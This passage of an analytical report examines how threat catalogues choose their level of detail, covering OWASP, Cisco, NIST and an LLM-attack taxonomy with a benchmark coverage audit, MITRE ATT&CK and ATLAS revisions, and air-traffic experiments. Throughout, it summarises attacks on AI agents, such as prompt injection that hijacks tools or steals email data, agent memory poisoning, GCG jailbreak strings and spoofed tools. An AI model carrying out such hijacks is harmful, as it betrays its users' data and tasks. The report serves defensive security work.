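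OWASP's list for agents instead names the result of an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "Agent Goal Hijack" as manipulating an agent's natural-language input to change its goals, steal data or take over its work. This draws attention to what the assistant could do after a successful attack, but does not distinguish an employee's prompt from a stranger's email. The list as summarised in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* has separate entries for poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents, so a team has to read several entries to follow one attack.

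### How catalogues treat conventional threats

A catalogue's publisher can include conventional threats, refer readers to another catalogue for them, or leave them out.

Cisco's taxonomy includes many conventional threats, such as stolen credentials, weak access controls and SQL injection. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers combine methods, for example using prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. A single list makes such combinations easier to see, but it is longer, and Cisco's covers conventional threats rather coarsely. One subtechnique covers SQL injection, running unauthorised commands and cross-site scripting (getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser). Programmers prevent these in different ways, so the rule for splitting supports separate entries for them more than for some of the 25 kinds of harmful content.

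A team could also mistake partial coverage for complete coverage. For example, an attacker can copy the image-classification firm's model by logging in through the jump host. Under Cisco's objective for model theft, the firm would find attacks that rebuild the model or its training data, but no entry for copying the model file. It would have to find "Credential Theft" under a different objective and connect the two itself. Huwyler has a single entry for "Model Extraction/Theft", which could cover both routes but doesn't indicate that they need different controls.

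Huwyler includes software problems such as vulnerable machine-learning frameworks and tampered container images (packaged copies of software ready to run), but has no entry for stolen passwords. Huwyler also covers failures without an attacker, and criticises MITRE's ATLAS for leaving them out, since some of these cost a business more than attacks do. Listing drift and data theft together makes sense for somebody setting aside money against all AI losses, but a security team would have to skip the entries that belong to other departments. Microsoft's failure modes also mix attacks and accidents, and include one entry for ordinary software exploits.

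OWASP's LLM list covers some conventional weaknesses directly and links to other catalogues for more. Its ten categories include supply chain risks and improper output handling, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The 2026 edition maps to NIST, ATLAS, OWASP's own agent list and the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. This keeps the list short and leaves the details to people who already maintain them. However, a busy team may never open the other catalogues, and someone has to update the mappings whenever the list or a linked catalogue changes.

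The NIST taxonomy defines attacks on models carefully and leaves conventional threats to other catalogues. This avoids repeating decades of other work, but a team that uses the taxonomy alone will miss the jump host. The Berryville analysis also leaves out most attacks on infrastructure.

Iyer and colleagues have the narrowest scope. They include only attacks on a model in use, because attacks during training involve a different kind of attacker and other surveys already cover them. Their software found 414 types of training-phase attack, which they released as data but left out of the taxonomy. They also exclude two STRIDE categories, spoofing and repudiation, because they hold that neither applies to attacks on a model in use. Cisco's report has an apparent counterexample, in which an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool and the agents connect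 to the wrong one. Iyer and colleagues might classify this as hijacking a tool, but a team would then get no hint that it should verify the tool's identity.

### An audit with 507 categories

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. This gave 6,366 mentions, but many papers used different names for the same attack. GCG, a method that automatically searches for strings of text that make a model answer requests it should refuse, appeared under 29 names. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks.

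The researchers designed the hierarchy themselves and used software to place the attacks in it, with the LLM making about 95% of the placements. Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. They added the other 106, including the leaf for calendar invitations, from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

Human reviewers checked 200 of the LLM's placements and judged 92% correct. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the same 200 attacks. The two models agreed on the attacker's target (four options) in 94.5% of cases, and on both target and technique (24 combinations) in 80.5%. For 115 attacks labelled by two people, agreement on the leaf categories reached a kappa of 0.70, so people can apply even very fine categories with some consistency, at least when they work from research papers rather than incomplete incident reports.

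The 24 combinations form a grid that Iyer and colleagues used to audit benchmarks, the public test suites for attacks on LLMs. The four rows are the attacker's targets: getting a model to produce harmful output, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, grouped by the defence they get around. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover two others, for indirect injection that hijacks tools or steals information. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in the table, although Iyer and colleagues describe the three benchmarks as having no cells in common.

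None of these benchmarks tests for service disruption or for attacks through a model's internal workings. Three more benchmarks that the researchers checked add no new cells. The gaps matter in practice, since one published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) while still giving correct answers, which could leave the owner with a very large bill.

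Even with 507 leaves, some are still broad, and 60 contain ten or more distinct techniques each. The largest, for subtly altered images, contains 126 attacks. The researchers propose dividing it into gradient-based changes, changes made with diffusion models, adversarial patches and typography. They would divide the GCG leaf, which contains 67 attacks, by details of the search.

Some of these proposals are more useful to a defender than others. Typography attacks put words in an image, and a team could counter them by extracting the text and running it through the usual filters. That would do nothing against a patch with no words, so separating the two passes the rule for splitting. Separating the GCG variants helps researchers compare search methods, but a defender who sees only the resulting string may respond to all of them the same way.

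The proposed splits would not change the main coverage result. The six largest broad leaves are all in the harmful-output row, so splitting them mostly adds leaves to cells that already have some. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, may be an exception. One part of that leaf might move to the disruption row, but the cell it would enter already has seven leaves and no benchmark.

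Coverage is very different when measured by leaves. About 81% of the leaves are in cells that some benchmark covers, because researchers have written so much about getting models to produce harmful output. The row for that threat contains 377 of the 507 leaves, compared with 27 for disruption. An editor could also inflate the figure to 89% without adding any tests, by splitting every leaf in the covered cells in two.

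The measure by cells has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the researchers drew the grid. Splitting a row can raise the figure, although Iyer and colleagues claim that splitting rows or columns can only lower it. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in the row for harmful output. If an editor divided that row in two and HarmBench covered the same four techniques in each half, the total would rise from 25% to 33%, or ten cells out of 30. The finding that no benchmark covers disruption would still hold however that row was divided, since dividing it wouldn't create a test.

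None of the taxonomy's 507 leaves is in the grid's cell for stealing information by indirect injection, although two benchmarks test that attack and the stranger uses it against the email assistant. The researchers put 45 of the 49 leaves for indirect injection under hijacking and the other four under disruption. Their prompt-injection categories mostly describe how the instructions arrive, but a team that wants to prevent data theft also needs to know the attacker's goal.

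### Expert judgements of detail

Shostack's review of the Berryville analysis describes one practitioner's experience of using a long list. He first had trouble telling the risks apart. Two of the risks to raw data are "data confidentiality" and "storage", and he would have expected storage to include confidentiality. The list also mixes attacker actions, things that could go wrong, and their effects. Some names puzzled him, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data.

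He also noticed that broad risks, such as an attacker tampering with the inputs, recur across the components and make the list feel redundant. He thinks the Berryville analysis would have had less overlap between risks but more redundancy if it had also covered the flows of data between components.

Shostack regards these as challenges rather than fatal flaws. He sees the 78 risks as more like a library than a checklist, and thinks the core of the document's analysis could become a tool for other people's analyses. He wanted to know when people were expected to use each list, and whether the document was meant for a series of meetings among senior engineers. That would be a much larger project than a session with STRIDE.

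Other experts disagree about whether ATLAS is too detailed or not detailed enough, and both sides could be right because they want different things from a catalogue. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen find ATLAS too detailed for classifying vulnerabilities (weaknesses that attacks exploit), because readers can't see at a glance which parts of a system are affected. They propose describing each vulnerability by three phases of development, seven properties such as privacy and safety, and seven degrees of effect. Chang and colleagues say ATLAS has gaps, particularly for agents and harmful content.

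Publishers' own comparisons are weak evidence of whether a catalogue has the right amount of detail. Cisco's report rates five sets of frameworks on seven aspects of coverage and gives its own framework a "Yes" on all seven, while none of the others gets more than one. Huwyler classified all 133 incidents in a sample, but 81 of them went into the misuse domain, so this is little evidence of whether the 53 finer labels work. OWASP tested its experts' ranking against thousands of incidents for the 2026 edition, which is a better check on the order of the ten risks but does not test whether ten is the right number.

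Comparing catalogues can reveal overlaps and missing entries, but it can't show whether anyone works better with a given one. An engineer might find more real threats with Cisco's 112 subtechniques than with OWASP's ten risks, or might give up before finishing the longer list. To find out, people would have to analyse the same system with different catalogues. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack similarly suspects that Berryville's list works better for specialists in machine-learning security than for machine-learning engineers or general security staff, and notes that somebody could test this.

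## Why MITRE split and merged its categories

MITRE has repeatedly revised ATT&CK, its catalogue of what attackers do in real computer networks, and explained what was wrong with earlier versions. ATT&CK sorts behaviour by tactic, which is what the attacker wants at that moment, and by technique, which is how the attacker gets it. For example, an attacker who wants to keep a foothold in a network (the tactic "Persistence") might set a program to run every night (the technique "Scheduled Task/Job").

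MITRE's researchers built the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 for exercises on part of MITRE's own network. The first public version had 96 techniques in May 2015 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018, revised 2020). The total rose to 121 by July 2016 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2016) and to 169 a year later, when the catalogue expanded to cover Mac and Linux computers (MITRE, *Updates*, 2017). By early 2020 there were 266.

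### The 2020 reform

By then, the techniques varied greatly in breadth. Donohue, Nickels and Graeber contrast two of them in *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*. "Process Injection", which means running malicious code inside another program's process, covered many methods. "DLL Search Order Hijacking" was a single way to get Windows to load the wrong file, yet it had the same rank in the list. Strom and colleagues say this imbalance made ATT&CK hard to display, and that the catalogue's size made it hard for people to see the purpose of some techniques.

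MITRE's answer was to add a level of sub-techniques beneath the techniques. Strom and colleagues give six goals for it:

- Make techniques similar in breadth across the catalogue.
- Reduce the number of techniques to a manageable level.
- Let editors add sub-techniques easily, so that they need to change techniques less often.
- Show that a technique can have many variants that defenders should consider.
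- Make it simpler to add new kinds of technology whose techniques overlap with existing ones.
- Allow more detailed advice on how to observe a behaviour on a particular platform.

The second and fourth goals would conflict in a flat list, because showing more variants means adding entries. With two levels, MITRE could shorten the list that people read first while making the whole catalogue longer. In the March beta, 266 techniques became 156, plus 260 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2020). The finished release in July had 272 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2020), which brought the total number of entries from 266 to 428. Accounts that mention 260 sub-techniques are using the beta figure.

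MITRE gave a short reason for each new or removed entry. These are some typical ones.

| What MITRE did | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Created a broader technique | Hijack Execution Flow | To group ways of placing code where a legitimate process will run it |
| Broke up a technique | Brute Force, into password guessing, cracking and others | The old entry already described these behaviours |
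| Combined two techniques | New Service and Modify Existing Service | Both fit in one sub-technique, Windows Service |
| Removed a technique | Commonly Used Port | Redundant, and true of most harmless network traffic |
| Removed a technique | Hypervisor | No known use by real attackers |

The removals are the easiest to justify, because an entry that describes most harmless traffic can't help anyone spot an attack. Other changes have more to do with tidiness. MITRE added sub-techniques for discovering local, domain and cloud accounts "for parity with Create Account", which has the same three divisions. Matching divisions make a catalogue easier to learn, but they meet the rule for splitting only if the three kinds of discovery need different treatment.

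Each sub-technique has exactly one parent. Strom and colleagues chose this rule to avoid complicated, hard-to-maintain relationships, although they acknowledge that a second parent would sometimes have made sense. The difficult cases were techniques that serve several tactics. In the 2020 version, Process Injection could help an attacker gain privileges or avoid detection, but its variant Process Hollowing only helped avoid detection. MITRE therefore let a sub-technique have fewer tactics than its parent.

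MITRE would have preferred a consistent structure, but it left some techniques without sub-techniques. Techniques such as "Two-Factor Authentication Interception" had no natural subdivisions, or did not fit under a broader technique. Leaving them undivided seems wiser than giving a technique a single sub-technique, as Cisco often does. MITRE also decided against always dividing by operating system. That would have turned the three entries for local, domain and default accounts into nine, with separate Windows, Mac and Linux versions containing much the same content.

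Another rule deals with vague incident reports. Analysts file a behaviour under a sub-technique if the report has enough detail and under the parent technique if it doesn't, but never under both. They then don't have to guess at a subcategory, but counts for individual sub-techniques will be too low because some cases stay with the parent.

### The work of relabelling

ATT&CK users had to redo their own labels after the reform. Red Canary, the security company where Donohue and colleagues worked, had more than 1,000 active rules for detecting attacks, all labelled with ATT&CK techniques. It also had hundreds of tests that imitate attacks, organised in folders by technique.

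MITRE supplied a file that matched old techniques to new ones, and Red Canary's staff wrote a script to relabel everything that had a single successor. The script did less than they had hoped, because Process Injection now had eleven sub-techniques and somebody had to read each test to see which kind of injection it performed. Many tests also mentioned technique numbers in places the script could not safely change. People eventually reviewed all the rules and tests by hand.

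Red Canary divided the work among its detection, intelligence and research teams. Donohue and colleagues think this saved time but may have made the work less consistent, because people interpret techniques differently. They don't say how many hours it took. If each rule took ten minutes, 1,000 rules would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's time, not including the tests.

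The company's reviewers found duplicate tests, corrected errors, and compared what each rule was meant to catch with what it had caught. Donohue and colleagues say that the labels became much more consistent and that sub-techniques let them judge their detection coverage with more confidence. Some of these benefits came from the review itself, which a company could do without a new taxonomy. Nickels also co-wrote MITRE's paper on ATT&CK's design, so this assessment is not entirely independent.

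Users of ATT&CK also have to repeat the work of adapting to changes. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, note that MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year, while tools built on it are usually tied to the version that was current at the time. Most updates are much smaller than the one in 2020. After that update, Red Canary decided not to relabel its published reports, so anyone comparing its older reports with newer ones has to translate between the two schemes.

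### The end of Defense Evasion

In April 2026 MITRE split "Defense Evasion", one of the tactics into which it groups techniques. MITRE had defined it as the techniques attackers use to avoid detection, and its examples included disguising malicious files and uninstalling security software. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* has notes from a talk in which Cat Self of MITRE explained the plan. The tactic had more than 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground".

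Self mainly argued that a tactic should be a goal, such as getting into a network, whereas attackers try to evade defences throughout an attack. This is not a very convincing reason for the split, because one of the two replacements is "Stealth", and attackers also try to stay hidden throughout an attack.

A better reason is that defenders need to respond differently to the two categories, which is enough to satisfy the rule for splitting. In MITRE's *Stealth*, the attacker blends in with normal activity and leaves the defences intact, while in *Defense Impairment* the attacker interferes with them directly. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), an analyst who receives an alert about possible stealth should search for related evidence, since the activity may be innocent. If somebody has disabled a security tool, the analyst should contain the attack immediately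 and check whether the tool still works.

MITRE still lists some techniques under both new tactics because an attacker's intent is not always clear. D3 Security advises treating the split as an aid to triage rather than a strict partition.

This distinction had been in the catalogue at a lower level since the 2020 reform, when MITRE created a technique called "Impair Defenses" to group ways of stopping a defence from working. Six years later it promoted the idea to a tactic, merged the old technique with two of its sub-techniques, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. Editors can't always tell in advance which level a category belongs on, and a category may need to move as the catalogue grows.

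The April change can also make existing reports incomplete without warning. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. A report that searches for TA0005 will still run, but it will no longer include attackers who disable security tools unless somebody adds TA0112. An error message might have been safer, because the report's owner would have known to fix it. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how the company's customers can find and relabel their own rules. Its software no longer offers the old categories to anyone creating or editing a rule.

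MITRE has also considered merging categories that described steps rather than purposes. According to D3 Security's notes, MITRE staff examined 269 recorded cases of attackers modifying the Windows registry, a database of settings. In almost all of them, the change was a step towards something else, such as keeping access, so the staff proposed deleting "Modify Registry" as a technique. This is a good way to test a category because it relies on how the category has been used, not only on whether its definition makes sense.

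### Whether the top level stayed manageable

MITRE's *Updates* for October 2020, April 2026 and October 2026 show how the catalogue developed after the reform. The figures are for Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services.

| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 266 | 0 | 266 |
| July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 |
| October 2020 | 177 | 348 | 525 |
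| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

The reform cut the list of techniques by 110 entries, and the list has since grown by 71. Part of that growth came from a wider scope. In October 2020 MITRE replaced PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations, with two new tactics in Enterprise, and it added network devices in the same release. These changes probably explain much of the increase from 156 techniques to 177 in three months.

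Growth has been slower since then. Enterprise gained 50 techniques and 131 sub-techniques in the next six years, so nearly three-quarters of the increase was in sub-techniques, as MITRE had hoped. At the same rate, about eight techniques a year, the number of top-level techniques would return to 266 in 2031.

MITRE's goal did not include a number, so it is hard to say whether 227 is manageable. It is probably too many for someone who wants to read the whole list in one sitting. But users can start with the 15 tactics and open only the ones they need. The trouble with Defense Evasion suggests that this works poorly when one tactic holds too many techniques, so the number of entries users see at each step may matter more than the total.

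MITRE was evidently satisfied enough with sub-techniques to extend them, in April 2026, to the part of ATT&CK that covers industrial control systems. For instance, the separate techniques "Default Credentials" and "Hardcoded Credentials" became sub-techniques of "Insecure Credentials". Between April and October, the number of sub-techniques in that part rose from 18 to 26, while the number of techniques fell from 79 to 78.

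All of this is evidence of what maintainers found awkward and how they tried to fix it, not of whether defenders stopped more attacks afterwards. D3 Security, which sells software for security teams and helps its customers with the transition, makes a similar point about the April release. It says that the release didn't change how attackers behaved, and that new labels make reports more accurate without making a network more secure.

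### ATLAS and the strength of evidence

ATLAS applies the structure of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems, and it has grown quickly. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021), and 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It is still much flatter than ATT&CK, which has about two sub-techniques for each technique.

Later figures are less certain. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for November 2025, and an unofficial guide, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for February 2026. Another guide, also titled *MITRE ATLAS*, warns that such figures come mainly from Vectra AI rather than from MITRE's own list of changes. The guides may therefore be repeating one source rather than confirming each other.

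Many of the recent additions concern AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques it developed with the company Zenity. One new technique is "AI Agent Context Poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent relies on when it acts. It has one sub-technique for the agent's memory and another for a single conversation, or thread. The division is useful to the company with the email assistant, because ending the conversation may remove a malicious instruction from the thread but not from the agent's memory.

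Another new technique, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", covers stealing data through an agent's own tools, as the stranger does with the email assistant. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The old name referred only to plugins, which are one way of connecting a model to other software. Broader names should need changing less often as products change.

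In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that one project with sixteen companies contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so readers can learn about new attacks sooner than they would from ATT&CK. But an organisation that labels its tests with ATLAS now has up to twelve versions a year to keep up with. It could update its labels twice a year and check the monthly changes only for threats it has missed.

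MITRE has also given ATLAS a way to shorten the list without merging anything. Since September 2025, each technique has had a maturity level, which records the strongest evidence that the technique works:

- *Feasible*: researchers have made it work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

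Users can filter the catalogue by these levels. A team with little time might look only at realized techniques, while researchers who design defences might be most interested in feasible ones. In 2020, ATT&CK's editors deleted several techniques that real attackers weren't using, rather than label them. Labelling seems better suited to AI, because the systems are new and attacks described in research could easily appear in real incidents within a year or two.

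The filter's levels show whether an attack has happened, but not how often, and one incident anywhere is enough for the highest level. An attack that victims rarely notice may also stay at a lower level for a long time. Membership inference is a plausible example, because the attacker only sends queries and the owner of the training data sees no loss. A hospital with a model trained on patients' records should not dismiss it just because nobody has reported an incident.

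ATLAS has also changed which tactics it includes, such as lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and command and control (communicating with machines the attacker has taken over). This matters to teams that want one catalogue for both attacks on models and conventional threats. The 2021 version had 16 tactics, including both of these, because it imported all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. By September 2025 ATLAS had 15 tactics, and Vectra AI counts 16 again from November. Descriptions of ATLAS can therefore disagree simply because they concern different versions. A team that needs either tactic should check whether the version it plans to use includes it, and can find the conventional techniques in ATT&CK in any case.

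### A detailed catalogue with a shorter view

Strom and colleagues recommend other MITRE catalogues to people who want an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has to serve both researchers who want very fine distinctions and analysts who have to label many reported vulnerabilities quickly.

CWE has four main levels of abstraction, called pillar, class, base and variant. A pillar is the broadest kind of weakness. A class is narrower but still not tied to a particular language or technology. A base weakness is specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent it, and a variant usually concerns one language or technology. Injection, for example, is a class. SQL injection is a base weakness beneath it, and SQL injection through Hibernate, a database library for Java, is a variant.

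The catalogue also has views, which are selections of entries arranged for a particular use. One view, for the simplified mapping of published vulnerabilities, contains only a small part of the catalogue, mostly classes and base weaknesses, so an analyst can choose a label without searching every variant. Entries keep the same numbers in every view, so a researcher can later look up the narrower entries beneath the analyst's label.

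MITRE shortened ATT&CK's top level for everyone, while CWE's editors kept the full catalogue and made a smaller selection for people who needed one. An AI catalogue with hundreds of entries could include a similar selection for design reviews. Someone would have to choose the entries and revise the selection as attacks changed, but users of both versions would share the same definitions, and nobody would have to maintain a mapping between two catalogues.

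### Why full coverage is a poor goal

MITRE warns against treating 100% coverage of ATT&CK as the target, even though a detailed catalogue makes it tempting to count the entries a team has dealt with. Strom and colleagues say that covering every technique is unrealistic and that ATT&CK is not a checklist.

Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to learn about a network they have entered, so ATT&CK includes the behaviour. But support staff also run it whenever someone's connection fails, and an alert for every use would give the security team too many false alarms. Keeping a record that analysts can search later may be enough. Even a complete record of ipconfig use would not cover the whole technique, because an attacker can get the same information with a different command.

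Granularity can change a coverage score even when the defences stay the same. In 2019, a company with a rule that detected one kind of process injection could have marked Process Injection as covered. After July 2020, the same rule covered one of eleven sub-techniques. The finer list shows the gap more accurately, but it may also encourage the company to add coverage it doesn't need. For example, some of the eleven apply only to Linux, so a company with only Windows machines has no reason to spend time on them.

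Two case studies in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* support the warning. In one, the Center, part of MITRE, examined 144 Windows detection rules and found that their ATT&CK labels did not show how thorough or reliable the rules were. In the other, a study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, a high score for technique coverage hid gaps in detecting the different ways of carrying out those techniques.

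Strom and colleagues advise people who map their defences to ATT&CK to be able to explain which specific procedures those defences cover. The same advice suits a catalogue of attacks on AI models. A company that has tested its email assistant only against prompts typed by employees should record only that, rather than mark all of "prompt injection" as covered.

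## Experiments on catalogue size and user expertise

MITRE's revisions don't show whether people analyse a system better with a short catalogue, a long one or none. The most direct evidence comes from air-traffic management. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists about how they use catalogues and then ran two experiments (*A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, 2023).

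Catalogues do not necessarily help. Labunets and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which software designers who used security patterns (reusable solutions to common security problems) produced designs no more secure than those of designers who worked without the patterns.

### How experts said they use catalogues

The interviewees belonged to a security working group in SESAR, a European programme that develops air-traffic systems. On average they had 17.5 years of work experience and seven years of experience in risk assessment. They talked in four groups of five for about half an hour. The researchers then sorted their remarks by whether they concerned finding information, presenting it to others or validating it.

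The researchers started from Markus's 2001 theory of knowledge reuse, which holds that different people need different things from recorded knowledge. Novices who need expert advice have trouble finding the relevant entry and applying it to their case. Teams that keep records for their later use have more trouble finding details specific to their context.

From this, Labunets and colleagues predicted that three features of a catalogue would matter: a structure that makes entries easy to find, terms from the users' own field, and comprehensive content. They judged that the interviews supported the second and third predictions. They found only partial support for the first, because the interviewees asked for clear steps and practical guidelines but didn't mention how a catalogue should be structured.

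The interviews also showed that senior experts wanted to brainstorm before opening the catalogue, which the researchers had not included in their theory. One expert said it looked "more useful when used in retrospect". The researchers therefore revised the theory to say that novices use a catalogue mainly to find threats and learn their accepted names, while experts use it to check their work and share terms with colleagues.

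If this is right, a long catalogue is a bigger burden for novices than for experts. Novices have to search it without knowing what is relevant, and may feel overwhelmed. Experts already have a list of threats and can use the catalogue to look for gaps, so extra entries make their check more thorough. Shostack made a similar guess about Berryville's 78 risks. But the evidence about novices is weaker, because the interviewees were experienced professionals describing what other people need.

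The revised theory also separates knowledge of security from knowledge of the domain. A safety engineer may have worked on control towers for decades without doing a security analysis. Many machine-learning engineers likewise probably know the model well but have little practice thinking about attackers.

### Two catalogues for one control tower

Both experiments took place in 2014 and used a plan for a remotely operated control tower, in which controllers would watch the runway from a distant centre through cameras and other sensors. Participants received a list of the assets to protect and had two days to identify threats and choose controls. They all used SecRAM, SESAR's risk-assessment method, which was new to them.

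| | Domain catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Eurocontrol, the European air-navigation organisation | German Federal Office for Information Security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |
| Terms | Air-traffic management | General security |
| Links between threats and controls | Within the entries | In a separate section |

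Independent industry experts rated the threats and controls in each analysis from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Threats scored 2 if they were not specific to the tower, 3 if some were related to it, 4 if they were specific to it, and 5 if they were significant for it. The researchers didn't count threats, because participants could have copied any number of irrelevant ones from the catalogues.

That was a sensible choice, but the scale measures the relevance of the listed threats better than it measures how many the analyst missed. Someone who listed five well-chosen threats could score well despite overlooking others. Still, the assessors sometimes rewarded breadth. In *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments, Labunets (2016) reports that one assessor praised the best analysis for its wide range of threats. That analysis was also the only one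 to mention aircraft getting too close to each other.

The assessors agreed only moderately. Their Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls.

### Students with a short or a long catalogue

In the first experiment, 18 master's students with no background in air-traffic management worked in pairs. Five pairs used the domain catalogue and four used the general one. Each student also rated the method's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of catalogue had no effect.

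| | Domain catalogue | General catalogue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 3.33 | 3.08 | 0.24 |
| Quality of controls | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.50 |
| Usefulness for threats | 3.64 | 3.07 | 0.02 |
| Usefulness for controls | 3.71 | 3.21 | 0.01 |
| Ease of use for threats | 3.50 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| Ease of use for controls | 3.56 | 3.60 | 0.94 |

The student pairs with the short catalogue identified slightly better threats and slightly worse controls, but chance could easily explain both differences. The students still found the short catalogue clearly more useful. This is a reason to be careful with preference surveys, because people may prefer a catalogue that doesn't improve their work.

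The results do not show that the two catalogues work equally well. Labunets and colleagues also tested whether the difference in quality was smaller than 0.7 points, but the p-values of 0.06 and 0.09 were above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a margin of 0.7 is generous, since a full point separates "fair" from "good". A rough 95% interval for the difference in threat quality, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from half a point in favour of the general catalogue to a full point in favour of the domain one. Labunets and colleagues suggest that trainees could in principle choose whichever catalogue they prefer without affecting quality, but nine pairs of students are too few to support that.

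### Professionals with and without a catalogue

The second experiment had 15 professionals from Italian air-traffic companies, who worked alone. Nine reported some knowledge of security or privacy, and five of those nine worked without a catalogue. The other four and all six people without such knowledge had a catalogue. Of these ten people, five had the domain catalogue and five had the general one.

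| Group | People | Quality of threats | Quality of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge and a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Domain knowledge only, and a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Among people with security knowledge, those with a catalogue did much better (p = 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls). This is the strongest result in either experiment. With groups of four and five, the lowest p-value an exact test can give is about 0.016, which happens when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other.

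The comparison still includes only nine people. If one person in the group of four had scored two points lower, that group's average would have dropped by half a point. The researchers also compared the two groups on six measures, including ratings of usefulness and ease of use. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083, which no result from nine people could reach.

The label "security expert" also needs some caution. The thesis reports that only three of the 15 professionals had any experience of risk assessment, and none of those three had more than two years. The 2023 article states at one point that more than half of all participants had five to fifteen years of it, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis. The professionals were probably less experienced than the veterans in the interviews.

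The result is consistent with the theory that experts benefit from a catalogue as a checklist, and some participants with security knowledge described it that way afterwards. But the result doesn't show whether a longer checklist is better, because the published comparison combines users of both catalogues. Participants with a catalogue got better results than those without one, but didn't rate the method as more useful.

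Labunets and colleagues wanted to find out whether domain experts with a catalogue could match security experts without one. The two groups' averages were close, but the tests did not establish either that the groups differed or that they were equivalent.

The experiment also had no group of domain experts without a catalogue, so nobody can tell whether the catalogue helped the six who had one. They might have scored 2.50 without it. The experiment doesn't support Labunets and colleagues' claim that a domain-specific catalogue is the "second-best bet" for organisations that can't easily get security expertise, though that may still be good advice.

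The students scored above 3, but they worked in pairs and the assessors expected less of them, so their scores do not show that they did better than these professionals.

### One set of data in four publications

Two earlier papers use the same data as the other two publications, so they are not replications. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with air-traffic professionals. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016), which Labunets, Massacci and Paci presented at a workshop in August 2015, describes one with 18 master's students. Labunets's thesis lists both papers as partial publications of the chapter on the two 2014 experiments.

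Their conclusions differ, though. De Gramatica and colleagues reported that people with catalogues but no security expertise produced results "of the same quality" as security experts without catalogues. The thesis described the quality as "almost the same", and by 2023 the researchers considered the comparison inconclusive. The last conclusion is the most accurate, because finding no difference among eleven people is poor evidence that none exists.

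According to the workshop paper's abstract, students found the domain catalogue easier to use. The averages in the thesis and the 2023 article are slightly higher for the general catalogue, and neither publication reports a significant difference.

### Differences other than size

Even if one catalogue had clearly performed better in the student experiment, this would not have shown that its size was responsible, because the catalogues also differed in terms, structure, links to controls and scope. The general one includes natural disasters, human error and technical failures.

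The short catalogue has longer entries, averaging about 1.9 pages for each threat or control, compared with 1.2 pages in the general one. A typical entry in the short catalogue gives warning signs and past cases from aviation, so students may have found it useful because of those examples rather than because it had fewer threats.

The links between threats and controls seem to have mattered to the professionals. One user of the domain catalogue said that once they had identified a threat, finding controls was mechanical. A user of the general catalogue complained that it had no direct links. An editor could add them without removing any of the 621 threats.

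There were also complaints about length. One participant without a catalogue saw people nearby get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items. The researchers had tried to prevent this by preparing an index of about 55 pages, with the full text available electronically. The index may have helped the students cope, but it also means the experiment didn't really compare reading 155 pages with reading 2,500.

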